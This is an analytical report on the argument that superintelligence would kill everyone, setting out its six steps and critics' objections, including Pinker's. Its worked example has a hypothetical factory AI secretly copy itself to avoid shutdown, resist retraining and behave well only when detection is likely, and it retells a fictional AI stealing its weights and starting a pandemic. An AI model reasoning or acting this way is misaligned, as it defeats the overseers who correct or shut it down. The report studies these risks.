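# Objections to the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the dispute over whether it excuses AI's builders

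## The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, but executives at some leading AI companies say they plan to. For about two decades, a small group of researchers has argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill all humans. This report calls this the extinction argument. Some proponents think extinction is nearly certain, while others think it is only likely enough to act on, and that difference matters for almost every objection critics have raised.

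The fullest popular statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem since long before chatbots, and Soares is its president. They argue that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Jakub Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a 2025 review for the legal and security site Lawfare). They mean this literally, but they do not claim that today's chatbots could do it or that a safe superintelligence is impossible in principle.

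The book makes much of its case through parables. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay, covers the same ground more drily. Between them the argument comes to six steps:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Training grows systems whose goals nobody chooses or can read.
3. Those goals would not include human survival.
4. Instrumental convergence sets such a system against human interference. (Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a system the same reasons to survive, gain resources and avoid interference.)
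5. The system would win.
6. There is no second try.

### Why a system would have goals, and the wrong ones

The case for step 1 is that no known physical law caps intelligence at the human level, the companies expect large profits, and AI systems that do AI research could speed up the rest of the work. MIRI also cites progress in narrower fields, such as AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that in three days went from knowing nothing to beating any human, without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for superintelligence. Their thesis begins with "if", so a late arrival would postpone the danger without removing it, though it would change how urgent the matter is now.

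Step 2 concerns how engineers make these systems. They choose a mathematical structure and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, the "weights", until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the weights, and nobody can predict from them what the system will do in a new situation. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods, compared the engineers' part to "designing the principle of evolution" in an interview that MIRI quotes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour.

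An AI acquires goals through what its training rewards. The chess program Stockfish feels nothing, but it adjusts its moves to try to win whatever its opponent does, and the argument says it "wants" to win only in this sense. MIRI argues that finishing any long task in an unpredictable world requires the same disposition, so builders who train AI to succeed at long tasks will produce it whether or not they think about goals. This capacity to choose steps toward a goal without a person directing each one is called machine agency, and it does not imply consciousness.

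However, training evaluates a system's behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Proponents' favourite analogy is the human diet. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat that tracked good nutrition well enough until people invented junk food. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its builders intend, and a system that pursues other aims is misaligned. MIRI divides the problem into "outer" alignment, which is picking the right goal, and "inner" alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system at all. It regards the inner problem as more basic and thinks the field is nowhere near solving it.

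A common reply is that a machine clever enough to outwit everyone would also see that killing people is wrong. Proponents answer with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom (2012), a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allowed that there may be objective moral facts, and even that a fully rational agent would be motivated by them. He argued that the thesis would still hold, because a system could plan superbly but lack whatever further faculty responds to those facts, so it might answer ethical questions correctly without acting on the answers.

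Orthogonality says only that such designs are possible, which is a weaker claim than people on both sides sometimes take it for. Bostrom noted that it leaves open how hard it would be to give a system a particular goal, and Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* states that the possible designs include nice systems too. So orthogonality alone does not establish step 3, which depends on two further claims. The first is that training, like evolution, produces goals that are odd by-products of what is rewarded. The second is that very few of those goals are best served by keeping people alive. MIRI warns against treating ignorance of the goal as even odds, and compares this to a lottery player who reasons that a ticket has a 50% chance because it either wins or loses. The warning is fair, but the comparison assumes that training draws from the possible goals more or less blindly,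 which the more optimistic researchers deny.

Step 4 also goes back to Bostrom, who credited two papers that Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It can also do more if its future self still has the same goal, so it has a reason to resist retraining. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement, compare this to drivers headed for different places who nearly all stop for fuel. Bostrom limited his claim to "many" agents and "a wide range" of goals, and he listed exceptions. For example, an agent might rewrite its own goals to make its promises credible to others.

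### A worked example: titanium cubes

*Orthogonality*, another page of the supplement, uses the deliberately dull goal of making tiny titanium cubes. Suppose a company trains a system to run a factory, and the training unintentionally leaves it with the goal of making as many cubes as possible. The numbers that follow are invented.

Left alone, the system would make a billion cubes over its working life. There is a 10% chance that the staff switch it off before it makes any, so carrying on as normal has an expected yield of 900 million cubes. The system could instead start by copying itself to a computer the staff do not know about. This would reduce output by 1%, but a later shutdown would make no difference, so the expected yield would be 990 million. A system that picks the plan with the higher expected yield would therefore copy itself.

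The calculation has no term for fear, resentment or a wish to live. It also leaves out human welfare, which is step 3, and the staff appear only as a 10% risk to the cubes. If the goal were digits of pi instead of cubes, the second plan would still come out ahead, which is step 4. Letting the staff retrain the system to make bolts would also reduce the expected number of cubes, and so would leaving farmland and power stations to people if the system ever gained the means to turn them into cube production.

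If there is a 20% chance that the staff catch the copying and shut the system down for good, the second plan's expected total drops to 792 million, and carrying on as normal becomes the better plan. The system's goal hasn't changed, but it looks well behaved to anyone watching.

The example also shows when the argument would fail. If the goal carried a heavy enough penalty for acting against the staff's wishes, the second plan would score worse whatever its odds of success. The argument would also fail for a system that followed learned habits and never compared long-run totals. Philosophers discuss this part of the argument as the Problem of Power-Seeking. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, presents it as holding "under certain assumptions".

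### Why it would win, and why only once

In step 5, MIRI argues that a superintelligence would have the means to act on its motive. It asks readers to picture, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up in proportion, but answers that a fast enough thinker would plan and simulate extensively and run very few tests, as designers do with space probes. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the contest between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. They also spend three chapters on a story in which a system named Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and later builds microscopic factories.

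MIRI gives three ways that humanity's defeat by a superintelligence could lead to extinction. The system could take the sunlight, water and matter that people live on. It could remove people because they might build a second superintelligence with other goals. Or its industry could grow so fast that waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable, killing everyone without a fight. MIRI doesn't think trade would save anyone, and points out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

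Step 6 is why proponents do not expect ordinary engineering to fix these problems. Engineers mostly get things to work by failing and trying again. Proponents argue that a failed attempt to align a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again, and that tests on a system with no chance of taking over reveal little about one that has a chance. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. In the cube example, the staff who tested their system while they could still catch it would have passed it as safe.

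### Near certainty, and one chance in ten

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively. Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, a figure that Kraus thinks is premature. Some of the book's defenders prefer not to give percentages. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to one critic, maintains that the book's authors make a claim about what would happen and do not tell readers how confident to be. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who recommends the book, accepts its thesis in his *Book Review* with "probably" added before "dies".

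The weaker version holds that a probability of about 10% is enough to justify drastic action, because everyone's life is at stake. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives the reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he describes why a colleague, Jacob Tsimerman, left mathematical research for AI safety. Cutting the risk by a tenth of one percentage point would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a 10% risk amounts to about 830 million expected deaths. Gowers says he does not know how worried he ought to be, which is partly why he joined Tsimerman's advisory panel.

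The near-certain version of the argument requires much more confidence in each step than the weaker version does. Because the thesis is conditional, step 1 is taken as given. Suppose the other five steps are equally likely, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Each then needs a probability of about 98% for a total of 90%, but only about 63% for a total of 10%. MIRI does not reach its figure by multiplying, and it thinks many separate paths lead to the same outcome. Still, a reasonable doubt about one step seriously undermines the near-certain version and may leave the weaker one intact.

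Some well-known people hold the weaker version, though they give probabilities for different events. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, as Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.) MIRI quotes Hinton as giving 10% over twenty years in one place and more than 50% in another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

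Paul Christiano, who ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, uses a third measure, the chance of an AI takeover, which would not necessarily kill everyone. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts that chance at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He has written that "most people could die" if people permanently lose control of a superintelligence. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, reports wide agreement among safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but much less agreement that everyone would die.

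### What Yudkowsky and Soares leave open

In his review, Kraus takes the danger seriously but finds the thesis unproven. He names three questions the book does not settle.

Kraus first asks how hard alignment is, which bears on steps 2 and 3. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors, computer security and, above all, evolution. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, check progress and add clever test cases. The criticism seems right, within limits. The example of sugar and fat shows that selecting for one thing can leave a creature pursuing another, but not how often this happens when somebody is watching and correcting the process. It is therefore much better evidence that this might happen with AI than that it would. Kraus also thinks near-future AI systems could help with alignment research while being safe enough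 to use. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that any system able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus calls the second claim rather bold.

Kraus next asks whether a misaligned system would succeed (step 5). Sable gets past one obstacle after another, and Kraus reads the story as a list of obstacles that people could strengthen. Companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful one writes. Billions of other AI agents might also stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another against people, but that holds only if steps 2 and 3 are true of most of them.

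Last, Kraus asks what happens before anyone builds a superintelligence, which bears on step 6. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Kraus finds it implausible that its makers would do no real safety testing and that nobody would suspect an AI when the plague begins. He also sees no reason for a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everyone, unless the authors assume a sudden leap in ability.

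The cube example suggests that they need no leap, because behaviour can change suddenly even when ability rises smoothly. With those figures, the better plan changes as soon as the chance of getting caught falls below about 9%. But the example also partly supports Kraus, since real systems will misjudge their chances, and some will try too early and fail where people can see it. MIRI itself says that the first systems to plot against their testers are bad at it. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a mostly friendly response to the book, rejects its near-certainty on similar grounds. It argues that there will be a series of chances to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence, and that most of the effort should go into using them. Step 6 then depends on whether builders notice the early failures, and on whether a fix that works on a weak system still works on a strong one.

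Kraus spends little time on step 1 and does not dispute the logic of step 4. He ends by saying that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. His doubts therefore give a reader reason to reject the near-certain version of the argument, but not the weaker one.

### How the argument reached a mass audience

For years the argument circulated mainly among specialists. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing it, noted that nobody from Meta had signed. The sentence contains none of the argument's six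 steps and gives no probability, which probably helps explain how so many people could sign it.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose instead to talk openly about extinction, having concluded that plain speech works better than a milder substitute. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares describes dinners where people worried about AI raised the threat of terrorists with chatbots, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving machines wiping everyone out. Their book became a bestseller and received some unlikely endorsements. John Shanahan, a retired general who set up the US Defense Department's AI centre, wrote that he doubted AI was on course to cause extinction, but that his doubt might be a failure of imagination and guardrails were worth having anyway.

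The argument reached its largest audience in September 2026, two months after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and published a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted more than 110 million views of the post within days. Hubinger backed him the next day, writing in a post quoted by CBS News, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence.

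Both men qualified this, but their qualifications got less attention. Hubinger said in a follow-up, which Hindustan Times printed in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", as IBTimes Australia reported in its account of his resignation. So neither was departing from the book, whose thesis is also about a machine that does not exist yet. They differed on what to do. Coxon resigned, and said that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, which he believes is trying its best. Believing in a 10% risk is evidently compatible with either choice, so the weaker version of the argument does not settle which drastic action it justifies.

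### Where the objections strike

Critics who call superintelligence a confused or distant idea dispute step 1. Those who expect AI systems not to turn against people dispute steps 2, 3 and 4, usually by denying that training produces the kind of single-minded planner in the cube example. Those who think killing everyone is too hard dispute step 5, and partly step 6, since a system that tries and fails gives people another chance. Those who say nobody can give the odds dispute the probabilities rather than any of the steps. Their objection also applies to the weaker version of the argument, which relies on a probability of roughly 10% as grounds for action.

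The blame objection differs from the others because it concerns the extinction argument's effect on the people who hear it. Its supporters say that the argument leads people to blame the machine and so excuse the builders, meaning the companies, managers and researchers who design, train, test and release AI systems. Someone could accept all six steps of the argument and still make this objection, so proving the steps would not answer it.

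## The objection that superintelligence is a confused or distant idea

Step 1 of the extinction argument holds that people can build superintelligence. Some critics think this is incoherent, because intelligence is not something a machine could have vastly more of. Others think it is coherent but remote, because nobody knows how to build such a system and progress is too expensive and uneven to accelerate out of control. The first objection, if correct, would defeat the argument, while the second would only give people more time.

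### Pinker's case that intelligence is not a quantity

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is the best-known defender of the conceptual objection. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the extinction argument seriously, challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport, and offered written arguments instead. The first, as Alexander quotes it, is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull humans to smart humans to a machine that knows everything. Pinker replies that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

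He had made the case at more length four years earlier, in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defines intelligence there as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that is smart under professional rules may be stupid under college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expects "better and better gadgets" but never a superintelligence. He also doubts that anyone needs one, asking who cares whether the best self-driving car would make a good babysitter.

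People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared component *g*. Pinker does not object to IQ tests and accepts *g*, but he compares it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. In a later essay on Aaronson's blog, he adds that *g* measures differences among humans "within the restricted range they occupy", and he considers it irrelevant to AI.

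*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay on the blog Notes from the Circus, makes a narrower objection that doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined. It argues that extrapolation requires a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts, and nobody has shown that intelligence has one. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. Children do pass through those stages in order, but the order doesn't establish that the stages are a measurable distance apart. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, went further in a post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, warning of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", though it is hard to say what the 1,000 would count.

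This is a good objection to Wang's number, but step 1 does not need the number. If superintelligence means outperforming the best humans at nearly every mental task, it requires only that somebody can tell which performance is better on each task. Pinker's own definition of intelligence allows that comparison once the goal and the environment are fixed. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a pastiche that agrees with Pinker that intelligence is a mechanism, asks of the feared machine, "Smarter at what?" A superintelligence would be smarter at nearly every mental task, which does not require omniscience. Forecasts of *when* it will arrive do need a scale, so the measurement objection weakens those forecasts more than it weakens step 1.

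The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is vaguer and more open to this objection. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while a 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied it to about $100 billion in profits. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputes a commentary in Nature that declared that AGI already exists.

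Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology. An earlier version, the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), accuses those who fear AGI of two further fallacies: anthropomorphism, or attributing human-like goals, desires and self-preservation to machines, and assuming that superior calculating power would bring unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. Someone could accept both charges and still think superintelligence possible, because they concern what a powerful system would want and what it could do.

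### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted in 2022 that he had no principled definition of superintelligence. His example was an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would reach special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also copies of other great minds running at that speed, humans would have little left to do in intellectual life except follow the results. Aaronson argued that if a brain is a kind of computer, nothing in principle rules this out, and the remaining question is one of engineering.

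Pinker answered that in many fields Einstein was not a genius, and cited Einstein's proposal for a world government. He also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster would barely help. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", and I think he was right, because his example assumes a machine that has Einstein's knack for looking in the right place and then speeds it up.

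Pinker's remaining point holds up better. Thinking faster doesn't speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials, so scientists who think a thousand times faster will not make science go a thousand times faster. Science would still speed up, by an amount that depends on how much of the work is thinking. In a hypothetical case where thinking takes 90% of the time needed for a discovery and waiting for experiments takes 10%, thinking a thousand times faster makes discovery almost ten times faster. If the split is half and half, discovery is almost twice as fast.

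The share of research time spent waiting is large in medicine and close to zero in pure mathematics. Some of the most striking claims of 2026 come from mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, says he believes that he and the company's Claude model have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the feat the book attributes to its fictional AI, Sable. Common Dreams reported that nobody had yet verified the proof. Even if it is correct, it would be weak evidence about progress in fields where researchers have to wait for trials to finish.

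### Alexander's reply: abilities rise together

In his reply to Pinker's letter, Alexander starts from the common-sense view that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever quibbles one has about the word. He says that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point GPT models will be more intelligent than people. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophically dubious than that.

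Alexander then argues that the pattern behind *g* extends beyond humans. Researchers have found something like it in rats, primates and birds, and comparisons across species suggest that chimpanzees are smarter than mice in general. AI models show it too, since those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which he says found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering.

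That percentage describes differences between models. Someone who knows how good a model is in general can predict most of its standing on a typical test. The percentage does not mean that the model has 80% of the skills a human has. It also depends on which models are in the sample. If size improves nearly everything at once, a mixture of tiny and giant models will show a large common factor. This hardly weakens Alexander's argument, since he claims that size and training data do improve nearly everything at once.

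In 2022 Pinker expected separate gadgets for separate jobs. The evidence counts against this, because a single language model now does many of the jobs that involve text. But Newport (2026) points out in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that not everything called AI is so general. The systems that drive cars, play board games and study proteins have little to do with language models.

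### Can the pattern be carried past the human range?

Correlation among present abilities doesn't by itself justify extrapolating beyond people, because a common factor describes only the minds in the sample. The animal and AI data partly answer Pinker's point about restricted range, since rats and people, or GPT-2 and GPT-6, differ far more in ability than two people do. But every animal in those studies is at or below the human level, and the correlations don't show where improvement stops.

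Pinker's own comparison with horsepower illustrates how a quantity can be real and keep rising while each increase adds less of what people wanted it for. More horsepower makes a car faster, even beyond the most powerful car yet built. But because of air resistance, top speed rises with roughly the cube root of power, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the horsepower.

Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to put the limit at any particular point, including just below human level. That seems correct to me, but the evidence for it is the record of past improvement and the lack of a known barrier. The correlations support a different claim, that if improvement continues, it will probably be broad.

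Breadth matters because a superintelligence has to beat the best humans at nearly every task, including the ones it finds hardest. Taken at face value, the 80% figure leaves 20% of the variance specific to particular skills. Variance is the square of spread, so the specific differences have half the spread of general ability (the square root of 20/80). Suppose a model whose general ability has just reached the level of the best humans is tested on 20 skills. If the specific differences behave like independent random draws, its worst skill will trail that level by a little under one standard deviation of general ability, which is about how far a typical model in the sample is from the average.

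By this rough estimate, unevenness delays superintelligence but doesn't prevent it. Alexander reaches the same conclusion, arguing that if models keep improving, they will eventually pass people even at the things they are relatively bad at. The estimate's weak point is its list of skills, because benchmarks cover only what people know how to grade, and it is hard to grade a decision about which research question deserves a year of work. Models could lag much longer in abilities of that kind, and the 80% figure would not reflect it.

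Alexander borrows an argument from a mock proof, published by Garfinkel and colleagues in 2017, that machines can never be larger than humans. Its premise is that size is not one quantity, since some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat, and a snake is very long but only a few inches high. Yet a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person, since words like "bigger" are unclear only in close cases.

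The parody refutes the claim that intelligence has too many parts for "smarter than humans" to mean anything. A ship exceeds a person in length, height and weight, so it is larger however much each measure counts. But everyone already knows that ships exist, while it is still in dispute whether anyone can build a machine that exceeds people on all the relevant dimensions of intelligence, and the parody can't settle that.

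### What the measurements of 2026 show

Newport's objection is about engineering. He writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, they are "many, many key technical innovations away". He thinks making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. A reader replied beneath his essay that in a few months models had gone from scoring under 2% on ARC-AGI-3 to solving it completely. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments that tests reasoning without language.

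The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports almost as dramatic a rise, though the word "complete" needs a qualification. Humans can solve every environment. At the launch in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model plays. The same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The like-for-like rise is from about 0.5% to 62.7%. Even a score of 100% would only show that a model can match people at puzzles they can already solve, so the test cannot reveal superintelligence, but the rise does show how quickly a gap that looked fundamental can close.

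METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to work. Its "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR's tasks therefore can't show whether the trend has continued or changed since then. A 50% success rate is also far short of outperforming the best humans.

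Alexander relies most on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one number. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch finds that it has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before, which is evidence against the view that progress has stalled. But the index doesn't mark the level of the best human at everything, and its points are not known to be equal amounts of intelligence, so it can't show how many years remain before superintelligence.

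### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Many forecasts of early superintelligence rely on a loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Newport calls this a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The idea's age is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make the idea less likely to be true.

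In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) finds no evidence that any system had sustained self-improvement without human direction. Attempts made modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off, and human researchers supplied every major advance in design between 2023 and 2025. Progress was also becoming more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

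The finding that there was no self-improvement loop was reasonable at the end of 2025, but the numbers support it less than they seem to. MMLU scores can't go above 100%, so a model that already scores 90% can gain at most ten points, however much it improves. His graph of smooth progress is even weaker evidence. He calls its main line the "observed" trajectory, but he calculated it by feeding the growth in computing power through a known scaling formula, so it can't show whether AI is making AI researchers faster. Even if progress is smooth, AI can still pass the human level.

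Events since then have weakened El Louadi's picture, though the loop has not occurred. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own systems in May. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That figure relies partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

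AI can do a large share of AI research without speeding it up proportionally. If writing code is a third of the work, making it instantaneous speeds up the whole by only 50%. A sustained doubling of research speed would be much better evidence than AI's share of the work that the loop of AI improving AI had begun, and public measurements don't show one. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, Epoch's index rose about 16 points a year, close to its earlier rate. This doesn't rule out faster research, because researchers working faster on harder problems could produce the same rate.

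AI agents also still need people on longer tasks. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But humans still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security they had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the agents were limited mainly by poor judgement, as one might expect if benchmarks miss skills that are hard to grade.

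### Predictions that failed

Sceptics have a poor record of predicting what language models would soon do. In 2022 critics enjoyed GPT-3's failure to reliably add one trophy to two. Pinker doubted that larger versions would escape such blunders, because he thought they lacked a model of the world, and he observed that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief except as a stunt. Those blunders mostly disappeared. Alexander recalls that in 2023 Pinker pointed to models that couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *哈佛大学心理学家* that Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

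Alexander overstates this point when he suggests that Pinker thought further improvement implausible at every stage. When Pinker considered in 2022 whether the next models would avoid the old mistakes, he answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it" and added that success would not show them approaching general intelligence. The failed predictions do discredit the reason behind them, that training on text could not take a system past elementary blunders. But a later barrier may still exist, and Newport's claim that key innovations are missing will stay untested until progress either stops or reaches the human level.

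The other side has also made dated forecasts. In November 2026, Pinker (2026) noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that 2027 was about six weeks away. Alexander and his co-writers on *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, had given that as the most likely year. Pinker's criticism is slightly off, because 2027 is the scenario's year for superhuman AI, and the passage he quotes puts the extermination in mid-2030. Alexander and his co-writers also gave median dates somewhat later than 2027. A few more years of ordinary progress would still count against their forecast, whereas no length of delay could refute the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares, because it gives no date.

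## The objection that AI systems would not turn against people

Many critics expect that a superintelligence, if one ever arrives, would leave people alone. Some say it would have no motive to harm anyone, which challenges step 4 of the extinction argument. Others say builders can train decent motives into AI systems and are already doing so, which challenges steps 2 and 3.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

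Pinker thinks that people who fear a machine takeover wrongly assume "that intelligence implies a will to power", as he puts it in a passage excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* Humans happen to have both traits, he argues, but an engineered system could be intelligent without wanting power. He has also mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", a line that readers discussed in a forum thread, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. In emails that Hanania printed in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Pinker asks why an AI would have the goal of killing everyone unless a James Bond villain had designed it that way.

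Pinker is right that a brilliant system might have no interest in ruling anyone. The orthogonality thesis, which proponents of the extinction argument defend, implies as much. But the extinction argument doesn't rely on such an interest. Clark writes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that instrumental convergence requires no consciousness or desire for domination, only "competence aimed at a goal". The scenario that Pinker quotes at the start of his November 2026 essay may be far-fetched, but it fits that description. Its AI shows no interest in dominating people. It covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills the remaining humans because it finds them "too much of an impediment".

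Pinker's better argument is against the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, including human bodies. He says a system that pursued one goal while oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and give it power. But a system could know what its makers meant and not care about it, so pursuing something else would not show that it was stupid.

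The claim that nobody would give such a system power is a prediction about its builders, and Pinker himself has weakened it. According to IT之家, he now admits that he did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He also takes seriously the danger of AI agents without adequate constraints, so he evidently accepts that a machine can do serious harm without wanting to rule.

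### How much instrumental convergence needs

Competence alone does not make a system dangerous, since a pocket calculator is competent and harmless. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* considers competence aimed at a goal, in the form of a system that always takes the action with the highest expected score on some fixed measure. Such a system soon has reasons to control anything that could affect the score. AI Impacts allows exceptions for systems whose goals are easily satisfied or concern only the near future.

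These exceptions are not equally reassuring, as the titanium cube factory from earlier shows. In that example, the system raised its expected output from 900 million cubes to 990 million by copying itself to a hidden computer. Suppose instead that its goal covers only cubes made in the next hour, and the chance of a shutdown in that hour is one in a thousand. Copying would then reduce output by 1% to remove a 0.1% risk, so a short-sighted system would keep working and is safe in this respect.

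An easily satisfied system is still not entirely safe, because a modest goal removes most of its motive for seizing resources but leaves its motive for avoiding shutdown. Suppose the system wants one million cubes and has no use for more. With the same 10% risk of an early shutdown, it has a 90% chance of reaching the million if it carries on, and is nearly certain to reach it if it copies itself. It would therefore still copy itself, though afterwards it would have little reason to take over farmland.

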